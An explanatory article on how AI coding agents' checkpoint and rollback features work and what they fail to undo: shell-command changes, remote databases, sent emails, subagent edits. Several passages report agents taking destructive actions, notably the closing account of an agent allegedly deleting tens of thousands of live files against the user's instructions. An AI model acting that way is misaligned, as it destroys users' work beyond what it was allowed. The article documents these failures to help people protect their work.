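# Checkpoint and rollback features in AI coding agents and what they miss

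## What a coding agent changes, and what it would take to undo it

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work. It reads and changes a project's files, runs commands and calls online services, often without anyone checking each step. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and Replit Agent. Because agents make mistakes, such products let users return to an earlier point. A *checkpoint* is a saved record of part of the state at one moment, and *rollback* restores that part from the record. Product menus also call rollback "rewind" or "restore".

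A rollback may restore only part of what an agent changed, because it depends on what was recorded beforehand and some changes can't be reversed even with a recording.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the *harness*, has to act on that text for it to have any effect. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a *tool call*, which is one action for the harness to carry out, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the action, appends the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

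Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that final reply one *turn*, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. (Some of Anthropic's documentation counts each pass through the loop as a turn. Bolin's wider sense is the useful one for rollback, since a user who regrets a request usually wants the moment before it.)

Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a short session in which the user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. Of those five tool calls, only the edit was meant to change anything. But a test run can also leave behind logs, caches or database rows, so Anthropic is right to list the command-running tool with the editing tools among those that modify state.

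Rollback depends heavily on which kind of tool the model requests. A call to the *editing tool* contains the file name and the new text. A *shell command* is a line of text for the operating system's command interpreter. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run anything the user could run from the command line. The command may start a program whose effects can't be determined from the command itself. Calls to outside services often go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to tools. In these calls, the harness sends a request and receives an answer, while the change happens on someone else's computer.

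*UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from failures, formally separates the text a tool call returns to the agent from its *side effect*, meaning any lasting change the call makes outside the conversation. The text may not match the side effect. For example, one of the benchmark's faults lets a remote change go through but drops the connection before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives an error message even though the change was made.

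### One request, five changes

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to add a discount field to the shop's application. During the turn the agent does the following:

1. It edits `models.py`, the file that defines what a product is, with its editing tool.
2. It runs a shell command that deletes a folder of old test data.
3. It starts a development server, a program that serves the shop on the user's own machine for trying out, and leaves it running.
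4. It updates prices in a hosted database, which runs on another company's machines.
5. It sends a test email through an outside mail service.

The user looks at the result, dislikes it and asks to go back.

The easiest thing to undo is the conversation, the running record of messages and tool results. Early text-only tasks had nothing else to undo, and *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could backtrack in them with almost no overhead by truncating its history. A coding agent also runs commands that delete files, install packages and rewrite text in place, and those effects stay on the disk even if the history is truncated. If the shop's owner removed the whole turn from the conversation, all five changes would remain, and the agent would have no record of making them.

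Files and running programs are both on the user's machine, but restoring one doesn't necessarily restore the other. The development server loaded the new `models.py` into memory when it started, so it may keep running that code after the old file is put back. Many development servers watch their files and reload, which hides the problem in simple cases. Conversely, a program restored to an earlier memory state may be working with files that have changed since then. Dong and colleagues conclude that a rollback has to restore files and running programs together.

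The prices are *remote state*, data held by a service that the agent can read and change only through that service's interface. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Rolling back only the machine removes the report but leaves the corrections. In the shop, the same kind of rollback would leave discounted prices in the database but no discount field in the code. Databases still deserve a separate category because some of them can return to an earlier version, which a mail service can't do.

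An agent's actions can also reach people, who may already have read a test email by the time a checkpoint is restored. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when agents resume from an earlier state, lists mailboxes, payment systems and databases among the external systems that restoring an agent's checkpoint does not generally restore.

### Sandboxes and copy-on-write

A *sandbox* is a confined environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, in which the agent's commands run. People mostly use sandboxes to limit damage, but a container or virtual machine also helps with recovery, because software can save and restore the files and programs inside it as a unit. This doesn't restore anything outside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails, so an agent described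 as sandboxed may still make tool calls that run outside the sandbox.

Copying a whole sandbox before every risky step would be slow. *Copy-on-write* storage avoids most of the copying. A snapshot starts out sharing all its data with the original, and the system stores only later changes separately.

Suppose a project fills 1,000 disk blocks of 4 kilobytes each, with `models.py` in blocks 17 and 18. A snapshot saves the list of which blocks belong to each file but doesn't copy the blocks. When the agent changes a line in block 18, the storage system leaves that block unchanged, writes the new version to a free block, say 1,001, and changes the live list for `models.py` to 17 and 1,001. The snapshot's list still contains 17 and 18. Apart from the lists, the snapshot so far takes up 4 kilobytes of extra space, compared with 4 megabytes for a full copy, and rolling back only requires restoring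 the old list.

Deletion needs no copying at all. The test data drops out of the live list, but its blocks stay where they are for as long as the snapshot's list points to them. (The price is that deleting the folder frees no space.)

The saving is large because agents change little at each step. On a set of software-repair tasks, Dong and colleagues found that each step changed, on average, about 0.005% of the file system and 12.2% of process memory.

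### What "go back" would mean for each change

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The agent's edit to `models.py` is easy to undo if nobody has changed the file since. A saved copy of the old file is enough, the user can write to the file, and no outsider has seen it. But restoring that copy also erases anything the user corrected in the file after the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four variants of a small text file, and restoring the whole file erased the later correction every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit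 and kept the correction when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. The test used only tiny files with edits made one after another, so it doesn't measure how often the problem arises. It does show that returning a file to an earlier moment and removing the agent's changes give the same result only if nobody else has changed the file since.

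Restoring the deleted folder depends almost entirely on the first requirement. The delete command contains the folder's name but not its contents, so even a complete log of the agent's commands would not bring the data back. If no copy was saved before the deletion, the user has to find one elsewhere.

Undoing the launch of the development server mostly means stopping it, because no server was running before the turn. Stopping it does not remove any files it wrote. If the agent had instead shut down a running server that held an hour of somebody's work in memory, undo would need a *process checkpoint*, a saved image of running programs with their memory and open files.

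Restoring the prices safely requires a record of the old values, because reversing the calculation can give the wrong price after rounding. If the agent took 30% off a product that cost 19.98, the result would be 13.986, which the database would store as 13.99. Dividing that by 0.7 and rounding gives 19.99 instead of the original 19.98.

Even if the old values exist, the second requirement can still fail, because an account that can update prices may not have the right to restore a backup of the whole database. If the live shop uses the same database, new orders have probably arrived since the backup, and restoring it would delete them. Waghmare and Sufi produced this failure on a small scale. Their undo dropped a table the agent had created, which also destroyed a row that another writer had added later, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A more careful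 undo restores an old price only where the row still holds the agent's value. In their test, when somebody else had since changed the row, this conditional update matched no rows and left the newer value alone. It can't reverse a purchase that a customer has already made at the lower price.

The email fails the third requirement as soon as it arrives, because restoring the sender's saved state doesn't change what the recipient has received.

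Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, labelling 115 as irreversible and 333 as having no effect on outside state. These are draft labels made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the draft in only 75 of 148 cases, and where they differed, he nearly always chose a harder-to-undo rating. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined actual tool calls rather than available tools. Of the 998,481 calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session.

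That 0.8% is a rate per call, so a turn of 100 calls would contain nearly one irreversible action on average. Coding turns probably contain fewer, since agents built to write to customers must account for many of these actions. But software engineering made up almost half of the sample, so the figure doesn't reflect customer service alone.

### Restoring, compensating and withholding

"Undo" and "rollback" cover operations that work very differently. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, a count that combines mechanisms for reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an external effect such as a payment.

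Long before there were coding agents, database researchers classified actions by whether they must be, or can be, undone. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that takes effect as a whole or not at all, and divides those actions into three kinds. Some, such as work on temporary files, don't need to be undone. Others, such as ordinary database updates, are "protected", meaning the system can and must undo them if the transaction fails. The rest are "real" actions, which cannot be undone. Gray's examples of these include cash dispensers and airplane wings.

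*Restoring* puts a recorded copy of the earlier state back in place. Gray explained in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that word processors do this by keeping a journal of old values and stepping back through it. For the shop, one would want to recover `models.py` and the test data this way. The typical danger, as in the file test above, is that newer work disappears along with the mistake.

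A *compensating action* is a new operation that counteracts an earlier one and leaves the earlier one in the history. Gray compares it to bookkeeping, where an accountant who finds an error adds a correcting entry rather than altering the books. In the shop, it would be a second update that writes the recorded old prices into the rows. This may produce the same prices as restoring a copy, but it keeps the orders, and any program that reacts to price changes reacts to both updates. According to Guo and colleagues, the service must offer a suitable counter-operation, and somebody must have kept the information it needs. For the email, the nearest equivalent is a second email apologizing for the first, which the recipient still has.

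*Withholding* means that the action hasn't been carried out yet when the user goes back. The idea follows almost directly from Gray's definitions. An abandoned transaction must leave no visible effects, and nobody can undo a real action, so the system has to hold real actions back until the transaction is certain to go ahead. In the shop, the email would wait in a queue until the user had accepted the result, and going back would mean deleting a draft. This protects only what is still in the queue. It also has a drawback in this case, because the agent sent the email to test whether the mail service delivers, and an email held in a queue doesn't test that.

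## File checkpoints taken by the agent's editing tool

The simplest way to make an agent's edits reversible is to copy each file just before the agent changes it. The harness can do this because each call to the editing tool specifies which file to edit. Claude Code and Cursor both offer checkpoints of roughly this kind.

### How Claude Code saves and restores a file

Claude Code makes these copies automatically. In the shop, the sequence would be as follows:

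1. The owner asks for a discount field, and Claude Code creates a checkpoint for that prompt.
2. The model requests an edit to `models.py`. Before carrying it out, Claude Code saves the file's current contents.
3. The editing tool writes the new version.
4. If the owner later selects that prompt and asks for the code back, Claude Code writes the saved contents over `models.py`. It also deletes any file that the editing tool created during the turn.

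According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, the copies are stored outside the project, in the `.claude` folder in the user's home folder. They are plain text, so if the agent edits a file containing a password, the password may remain in the saved copy after the user removes it from the project.

ExAthena, an independent software library with a design adapted from Claude Code's, for example, keeps a folder for each session. Each edited file has a subfolder there, named with a code computed from the file's full path. Before every edit, the library saves the file's old contents in that subfolder under the next version number.

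File checkpoints need no special storage system, and whole copies take up little space because source files are usually small. But the checkpoints save only changes made through the editing tool, whereas a copy-on-write snapshot covers every file in the storage area, whichever program changed it.

The checkpoints are also fairly coarse, because Anthropic's agent creates one per prompt, not one per tool call. If the agent edits ten files correctly and ruins the eleventh, rewinding to the prompt undoes all eleven edits. A user also cannot remove an early turn and keep a later one. In Anthropic's example, the agent refactors a file (reorganizes its code) after the first prompt and adds tests after the second. Rewinding to the second prompt removes only the tests, but rewinding to the first removes both the tests and the refactoring.

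Claude Code keeps the file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. After 130 prompts, the user can no longer restore the files to any of the first 30. When a checkpoint is no longer among the most recent 100, Claude Code deletes the snapshots that no remaining checkpoint uses, but it keeps the first snapshot of each file so that its VS Code extension can show what has changed since the session began.

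By default, a session's snapshots are also deleted about 30 days after the session last saved one, and a later rewind may end with the message "No files were restored". Users can change this period, but the minimum is one day. Until the snapshots are deleted, users can close the program, resume the session later and still rewind, because Claude Code saves checkpoints with the conversation.

### Restoring code, conversation or both

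To go back, the user types `/rewind`, or presses Esc twice when the input box is empty, and picks an earlier prompt from a list. Anthropic then offers to restore the conversation, the code or both. (The same menu can summarize part of the conversation, which doesn't change any files.)

Restoring only the conversation leaves the new code in place but removes the messages that explain it, so the agent might assume the owner wrote the discount field. Claude Code also puts the original prompt back in the input box, so the owner could easily request a field that already exists. A capable agent will probably read the file and notice the field. Restoring only the conversation makes most sense when the code is good and only the discussion afterwards went wrong.

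Restoring only the code causes the opposite mismatch. The discount field disappears from `models.py`, but the conversation still contains the edit and the agent's report that it succeeded. If the owner then asks the agent to show discounts on the product page, it may write code that uses the missing field. Telling the agent that the edit is gone should usually prevent this. One benefit of keeping the conversation is that it still contains the failed attempt and any explanation of what was wrong with it.

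Restoring both brings the file and the conversation back into agreement. Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services, also does both when a user restores a checkpoint, as Kiro's *Checkpoints* explains. It is the natural choice for someone who wants to forget the whole turn, but it can also mislead the most. The shop's prices would still be discounted, with nothing left in the conversation to explain why. (An agent that receives the same request again may also repeat those actions, a problem for a later section.)

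For a turn like the shop's, it would be safer to restore only the code at first. The agent could then list what else it had done and help clean up, and the owner could restore the conversation afterwards.

Claude Code's menu only partly indicates what a restore will cover. It offers the two choices that include code only if the selected checkpoint has tracked file changes to revert, so they don't appear after a turn that changed files only through shell commands. A single tracked edit is enough to make them appear. In the shop, the menu offers "Restore code and conversation" because of the edit to `models.py`, even though the checkpoint doesn't cover the other four changes.

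### Checkpoints in the Agent SDK

The Agent SDK is a library that lets developers build Claude Code's agent into their own programs. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the SDK's file checkpoints work with three tools. Write creates a file or overwrites an existing one, Edit changes part of a file, and NotebookEdit changes cells in Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results.

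A rewind in the SDK restores files and leaves the conversation as it is, like "Restore code" in the menu. It takes more work from the developer, whose program must turn checkpointing on, request the identifiers of user messages, and save the identifier of each prompt the developer may want to return to. To rewind, the program passes one of these identifiers to `rewindFiles()`. If checkpointing was off in the original session, the function reports that it found no checkpoint and restores nothing.

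Tool results also reach the model as user messages with identifiers, but Anthropic doesn't treat them as checkpoints, so a program can't use this function to return to the middle of a turn either.

With the SDK, a program can rewind files without a person's involvement. In one of Anthropic's examples, the program checks for a condition chosen by the developer, such as a failed validation, while the agent is working. If the condition holds, the program restores the files to the latest checkpoint and stops. This could be useful for trying several solutions in succession. But nobody may be watching when a rewind is incomplete, so the program should check the rewind function's result, which includes a count of the files it skipped.

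### Edits that a rewind leaves in place

Changes made by shell commands are the largest gap in both versions, and the next section deals with them. Anthropic documents several others.

A *subagent* is an additional agent that handles part of a job in its own conversation. It has the same editing tools, but Claude Code usually doesn't include its edits in the session's checkpoints. The exception is a "forked skill", a set of packaged instructions that runs in a subagent, when it runs in the foreground. It then edits the project during the user's turn, and a rewind undoes its edits as usual. By default, forked skills run in the background, and a rewind doesn't undo their edits.

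Claude Code may leave background subagents' edits out of its checkpoints because these subagents can still be editing files after the user sends another prompt, so their edits don't clearly belong to one checkpoint. That doesn't explain why it also leaves out edits by other subagents that finish within the turn. Anthropic gives no reason, but most likely the checkpoints only record edits made in the main conversation.

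This gap is easy to overlook. If a subagent had made the same change to `models.py` with the same tool, a rewind would normally have left the new version in place. For such edits, Anthropic recommends Git, the version-control program most developers use to record a project's history.

Links are another exception. A *symlink* is an entry in a folder that points to a file somewhere else, and a *hard link* is a second name for the same stored file. Writing to either can change a file that other programs or projects use. According to Anthropic, rewinds before version 2.1.216 wrote and deleted through links, which could affect files outside the project. Newer versions skip linked files and leave the agent's changes in them.

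This affects settings files that a configuration manager links into a project, and packages installed by pnpm, a JavaScript package manager that uses hard links. After the restore, Claude Code shows a warning with the number of skipped files. The user can then reverse those edits by hand or ask the agent to do it. Anthropic says the user can see which files were skipped only if they turned on debug logging before the restore.

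The SDK also skips a file if its parent folder no longer leads to the same location as it did at the checkpoint. The reason is presumably similar, since restoring the file could put its old contents in the wrong place.

Checkpoints can also miss edits made outside the session, because Claude Code starts tracking a file only when the session's own editing tool is used on it. If the owner changes a file in a text editor, or a second Claude Code session changes it, the first session normally makes no copy. This is partly an advantage, since a rewind leaves alone any file the session never edited.

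Claude Code restores whole files, so it can erase newer work, as in Waghmare and Sufi's test. This can happen when two sessions have changed the same file. If one session adds the discount field to `models.py` and another then adds a stock count, rewinding the first session would remove both changes.

Claude Code also starts tracking a file only when the agent first edits it. Suppose the owner changes `checkout.py` by hand after the first prompt, and the agent first edits it after the third. Rewinding to the first prompt can't restore the file as it was then, because Claude Code never saved that version. It can only return the file to its state just before the agent's edit.

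### Cursor's checkpoints

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to its current documentation, the agent automatically saves the state of all modified files in a checkpoint before making significant changes. A staff reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* more specifically describes a checkpoint for every prompt that leads the agent to change code. The user can preview the files at a checkpoint before restoring it, which helps avoid overwriting newer work.

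A restore in Cursor changes only files and leaves the messages in the conversation. As with "Restore code" in Claude Code, the agent can still read about edits that no longer exist. Cursor's command-line version may behave differently, since *Rewind doesn't work when opening old chats in CLI* describes restoring both files and messages as the expected behavior. The user who reported the problem, on the version of 15 June 2026, could rewind in a new chat but not after closing and resuming it. In Claude Code, checkpoints remain available after a chat is closed and resumed.

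Cursor recommends checkpoints only for undoing the agent's changes, and Git for permanent history. An older version of the documentation from 2025 said that Cursor did not track manual edits and cleaned up checkpoints automatically.

Cursor's documentation says checkpoints are stored locally and separately from Git, but its staff have given conflicting accounts. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a staff member confirmed that checkpoints are separate from Git and don't use either of those commands. In *Revert/Restore Checkpoint Button Missing*, a staff member wrote that checkpoints "sit on top of git". The documentation is probably right, because a user in the second thread kept projects in plain folders without Git and had regularly restored checkpoints there until July 2026.

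Cloud agents have no restore button. When a user of version 3.1.17 reported the missing button in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, staff replied that this was deliberate, because cloud agents make their changes in a remote environment, not in the local workspace. In a local chat, the button should appear when the user hovers over an earlier message, provided the agent edited files after that message and has finished working. It doesn't appear on the most recent message.

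### Reports of failed restores in Cursor

Users have reported several faults on Cursor's forum. People mostly post there because something has gone wrong, so the reports don't show how often restores fail. But staff have confirmed some of the faults, which are quite different from one another.

The most worrying reports are of restores that appear to work but fail. In *Keep / Undo buttons missing and “Discard to checkpoint” not reverting changes*, a user of version 2.5.20 on Windows restored a checkpoint and found the files still changed. A second Windows user lost code in the same way, though restoring worked on their Mac. Staff traced the fault to the display of diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code. When the diffs were missing, the restore also failed, so the chat looked reverted but the files stayed modified.

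A user of version 2.5.25 described the same fault in *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, and staff gave the same explanation. The effect was roughly that of "Restore conversation" in Claude Code, but these users hadn't chosen it and might not have noticed.

For both cases, staff recommended making a Git commit before each agent session and running `git checkout -- .` if the restore failed. This is sensible advice, but unlike a checkpoint restore, the command leaves new files that the agent created and discards the user's own unstaged changes to existing files along with the agent's.

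In other reports, the checkpoints exist but the user can't reach them. *Revert/Restore Checkpoint Button Missing* began in July 2026 with a report about version 3.11.19. A user of 3.11.25 restarted the program several times and reinstalled it, but the button was still missing. Another user had the button in 3.9.16, and a third still lacked it in 3.16.29, built in August. Staff first called the problem an intermittent interface fault and later thought a change between versions had caused it. They gave no date for a fix in that thread, but according to a reply in *The "Cancel" button disappears*, a fix is in progress.

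*Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk* supports the idea that the interface is at fault. It describes a case in version 3.12.30 where about 69 checkpoint folders, containing saved files, diffs and metadata, were on the disk, and the agent could restore files by copying them back into the project. Staff suggested scrolling slowly through the whole chat or sending a short new message to make the button reappear. They also pointed to Local History, which records individual files independently of checkpoints.

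Users of earlier versions reported other problems. In *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user of 2.0.34 reported that undoing one agent's work also affected other agents' changes. Staff said it looked like a critical regression and suggested updating to 2.0.40. In *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, a user of 1.4.5 couldn't reverse a restore, although the confirmation window read "you can always undo this later". Staff tried it and found that it worked. Because a restore also changes files, a user who picks the wrong checkpoint needs to be able to undo it.

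### What the shop gets back

The owner should be able to recover the old `models.py`, the first of the five changes, with either product. This is because the main agent changed it with its editing tool, it is an ordinary file, and the owner wants to restore it right after the turn. Cursor also requires that the agent was working in a local chat and that the restore works as documented.

The agent deleted the test data with a shell command, so the editing tool never saved a copy, even though the data was on the same disk and may also have consisted of ordinary files.

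## Shell commands, and snapshots of the whole project folder

Unlike a call to the editing tool, a shell command doesn't have to name the files it will change. The programs it starts change files through the operating system rather than the harness. This is why Anthropic warns that rewinding can't undo file changes made by commands in Bash, a widely used command interpreter.

To cover shell commands, a harness needs another way to find out what they change, and it has to save the old contents before a command overwrites or deletes them.

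### What the text of a command reveals

The shop's agent deleted the test data with something like `rm -r old_test_data`. This is about the easiest case for a harness, which could copy the folder first because `rm` is the standard deletion command and the folder's name is in the text. But `rm -r "$OLD_DATA"` deletes whichever folder the variable names at that moment, and a small mistake can change the target. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the command interpreter reads a bare `~` as that folder.

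It is even harder to tell what a command will do when it runs a build script. `cargo build`, which compiles Rust programs, looks the same in every project. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a project that uses a malicious package, whose build script reads the user's SSH key (a login credential) and changes the shell's settings. Even a build with no malicious code writes to output folders and caches that the command doesn't name.

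`npm install`, run without a package name, downloads the packages a JavaScript project lists as dependencies, along with everything they depend on. It puts them in a folder called `node_modules`, which often ends up with thousands of files. It may also change `package-lock.json`, which records the exact version of each package. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes an agent called OPENDEV, gives `package-lock.json` as an example of what a log of the agent's own edits can't capture.

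### Reading commands, watching files and comparing folders

Nous Research's Hermes Agent identifies risky shell commands from their text. According to *Checkpoints and /rollback*, by Nous Research, the agent takes a snapshot before its editing tools run and before commands such as `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` (which edits a file in place), `git reset` and commands that redirect output into a file. It saves the whole project folder rather than trying to work out which files are at risk. This makes the method fairly forgiving, because a false alarm only creates an unnecessary snapshot.

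A miss is worse. `python cleanup.py` matches none of the listed patterns, even if the script deletes everything in the folder. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and 52 of them involved filters that judged a command by its text and not by its effect. To recognize every deletion, a filter would need to know `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and countless alternatives. (As with the complaints on Cursor's forum, these numbers don't show how often agents cause harm.)

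Software can also watch files while a command runs. An ordinary file watcher, like the one a development server uses to notice edits, doesn't help with deletions because it reports a change after the old contents are gone. To save those contents, the software has to intercept programs' file operations before they reach the disk.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that does this. When a program opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the changes to the copy. When a program deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent. The originals stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can go back one command at a time.

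In a test with 11 tasks that had hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, though the user could still reject them. Running the agent inside a new file system is probably the most complete way to undo what shell commands do to files, since it covers every file the agent can reach and doesn't depend on guessing what a command will do. But it is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to undo changes.

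Comparing the folder before and after a command works for any program that changes files in the folder, and it doesn't require a list of dangerous commands or a new file system. The main condition is that the earlier snapshot contains the old files themselves.

### How a shadow repository works

Most tools that compare folders use a *shadow repository*, a hidden Git repository alongside the user's own, where the tool stores snapshots of the project folder. Git stores the contents of each file under a code computed from those contents. A snapshot is a list that pairs each file name with its code.

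Suppose the list before the shop's turn pairs `models.py` with the code `a41f` and `old_test_data/orders.csv` with `77c0`. (Real codes are much longer.) After the edit and the deletion, a new list pairs `models.py` with `e902` and has no entry for `orders.csv`. Comparing the lists shows one changed file and one missing file, whichever program made the changes. The repository still holds the old contents under `a41f` and `77c0`, so restoring the files means writing those contents back to the folder.

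OPENDEV takes a snapshot by running `git add .` and `git write-tree` in a shadow repository, and saves the snapshot's hash with the session. To undo a step, it compares the current folder with the snapshot and restores the files that differ. The shadow repository shares no history with the user's own repository, so the snapshots don't clutter the project's Git history.

These lists resemble the ones in copy-on-write storage, but the first Git snapshot copies every file it covers. Git also scans the folder for each snapshot and reads any file that may have changed. This works on an ordinary disk and is fast enough for most source code. For very large projects, Cline's *Checkpoints* warns that snapshots can use significant storage and slow the agent down, and suggests turning them off if that happens.

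### When the agent takes a snapshot

Kiro CLI, the command-line version of Kiro, saves an initial checkpoint and then one for each turn in which files change. According to Kiro's *Checkpointing*, the user can expand a turn to see checkpoints for individual tool calls and compare two checkpoints before restoring one. The feature is experimental, so users have to turn it on. Outside a Git repository, they must also run `/checkpoint init`. Kiro deletes the shadow repository when the session ends, so a user who notices damage the next day may have no checkpoint to restore.

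It isn't clear whether Kiro CLI can undo changes made by shell commands. A shadow repository should make this possible. But Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, a later page about both the editor and the command-line version, describes checkpoints as copies of files that Kiro makes when its built-in tools change them, and excludes changes made by shell commands and MCP tools. This description may apply only to the editor, whose checkpoints work this way. Before relying on Kiro CLI for this, it's worth having it delete a throwaway file with a shell command and trying to restore the file.

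Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, makes a Git commit in its shadow repository after every tool call, including shell commands. The checkpoint for a call that deletes files therefore doesn't contain those files, and the user has to pick an earlier one to recover them.

Google's Gemini CLI saves a snapshot of the whole project after the user approves a tool call and before the call runs. The *Checkpointing* documentation mentions only tools that modify files, such as `write_file` and `replace`, as triggers. A snapshot taken before an edit can also reverse a shell deletion that happens after the edit. If the agent deletes a folder first and then edits a file, the first snapshot of that turn won't contain the folder.

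Docker Agent avoids this problem by taking snapshots at the start and end of each turn, as Docker's *Snapshots* explains. The table compares these tools.

| Agent | When it takes a snapshot | On by default? | Exclusions it documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro CLI | Each turn, with separate checkpoints for tool calls | No | Files outside the working folder; files not modified during the session |
| Cline | After every tool call, including shell commands | Yes | None listed |
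| Gemini CLI | Before a file-modifying tool runs | No | None listed |
| Hermes Agent (Nous Research) | Before an edit or a listed shell command, at most once per folder per turn | No | Files over 10 MB; folders with over 50,000 files; nested repositories; some folders such as `node_modules` |
| Docker Agent (Docker) | At the start and end of each turn | No | Ignored files; new files over 2 MiB; any folder outside a Git repository |

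### What a restore does to newer files

Restoring a changed or deleted file is simple if the snapshot contains it. Files created after the snapshot are harder to handle, because they may be the agent's mistakes or the user's new work.

Kiro CLI's default restore brings back changed and deleted files but keeps new ones. With `--hard`, it also deletes tracked files created after the checkpoint. If the agent in the shop example had also created a migration (a script that adds the discount field to the database), the default restore would leave that script in place, and it might run the next time somebody updated the database.

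Gemini CLI is supposed to return all project files to the saved state. A copy of its code on Hugging Face restores the saved files and then runs `git clean`, which deletes new files that Git doesn't ignore. If the official version does the same, a restore would also delete notes or code files the user had added since the snapshot.

As with file checkpoints, a full restore can also erase the user's own edits to existing files, because comparing folders doesn't show who made a change.

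Hermes Agent tries to protect edits the user makes by hand. Each time one of its editing tools writes a file, it records a hash of the contents. When the user restores a checkpoint, Hermes skips any file that no longer matches what it last wrote, as well as any file it never wrote. But a file that the agent deleted with `rm` or changed with `sed -i` also fails this check. Taken literally, the rule means that the default restore skips the files Hermes saved because it detected a dangerous command about to run. To restore them, the user would have to add `--all`, which also overwrites hand edits. Hermes saves the current state before restoring, so the user can undo the restore.

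The agents also differ in how they handle the conversation. Kiro CLI rewinds it along with the files. Cline offers to restore the files, the conversation or both, much like Claude Code's rewind menu. Gemini CLI restores both and then proposes the original tool call again, so the user can run it, change it or ignore it.

### Files that the snapshots leave out

Projects usually have a `.gitignore` file that lists files Git should ignore, commonly downloaded packages, build output and files with passwords. Docker Agent and OPENDEV copy these rules to their shadow repositories. This keeps the snapshots small, but a restore can't bring back ignored files. Cline claims to capture everything, including files that Git doesn't track, though it doesn't specifically mention ignored files.

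This can leave a project in a mixed state. If an agent installs a package and the user then restores an earlier snapshot, `package-lock.json` returns to its old contents, but `node_modules` still contains the new package. Reinstalling the packages usually fixes this, but it won't bring back the passwords in an ignored `.env` file that the agent has overwritten.

Snapshots can also miss work in nested repositories. If a project contains a second Git repository, a Hermes snapshot of the outer folder may store only a reference to one of the inner repository's commits, leaving out any uncommitted work there. Hermes blocks a full restore from such a checkpoint instead of reporting an incomplete restore as successful.

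Folder snapshots also don't cover the rest of the machine. This limit is serious because 42% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined involved harm outside the project, such as damage to system files or other personal files. Folder snapshots don't save running programs either. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a record of version-controlled source files also leaves out installed packages, service states and other parts of the environment that an agent may have spent a long time preparing.

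### Using ordinary Git instead

Cursor's staff, among others, recommend making a Git commit before an agent starts work. The commit saves every tracked file as it stood at that moment, regardless of which program changes the files later, and it doesn't expire when the session ends. Pushing the commit to a remote repository also keeps a copy in case the local disk fails.

Git's main weakness is that it saves only what it has been told to save. It doesn't include a new file until someone adds it, and it normally leaves out ignored files. It also has no copy of work done since the last commit. Among the reports of harm and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to recover from, for example with `git checkout`. Another 17% involved partial loss, such as uncommitted work, and 23% involved total loss.

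The agent can also run Git commands. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to tracked files, and `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders, including ignored ones if `-x is added`. An agent might run these commands to get a clean starting point, without realizing that it is deleting the user's unfinished work. Earlier commits usually survive, unless the agent deletes the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the local history. The agent can normally delete that folder like any other in the project.

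A shadow repository saves snapshots without the user having to remember to. Tools such as Gemini CLI, OPENDEV and Hermes keep it in the user's home folder, so a command that wipes the project won't delete the snapshots. An agent that can write to the whole home folder could still delete them.

### The report of 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* noted on 25 September that the post was no longer available, so the claim now rests on press accounts of one person's story.

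According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software for analyzing historical stock-options data, and told the agent to leave the working files alone. Ten repairs went well. The last one required a fresh copy of a test environment, and the old copy contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that lead to another location), which led to the live files.

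Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, adds that Claude Code allegedly wrote a Python script to remove the old copy. The script guarded against following symlinks, but it followed junctions, which are a different kind of link. Of the 55,550 files it deleted, 7,332 belonged to the test copy and the rest were live. The script also allegedly destroyed most of the local Git repository, leaving an index that listed 7,221 file paths but contained none of the files' contents.

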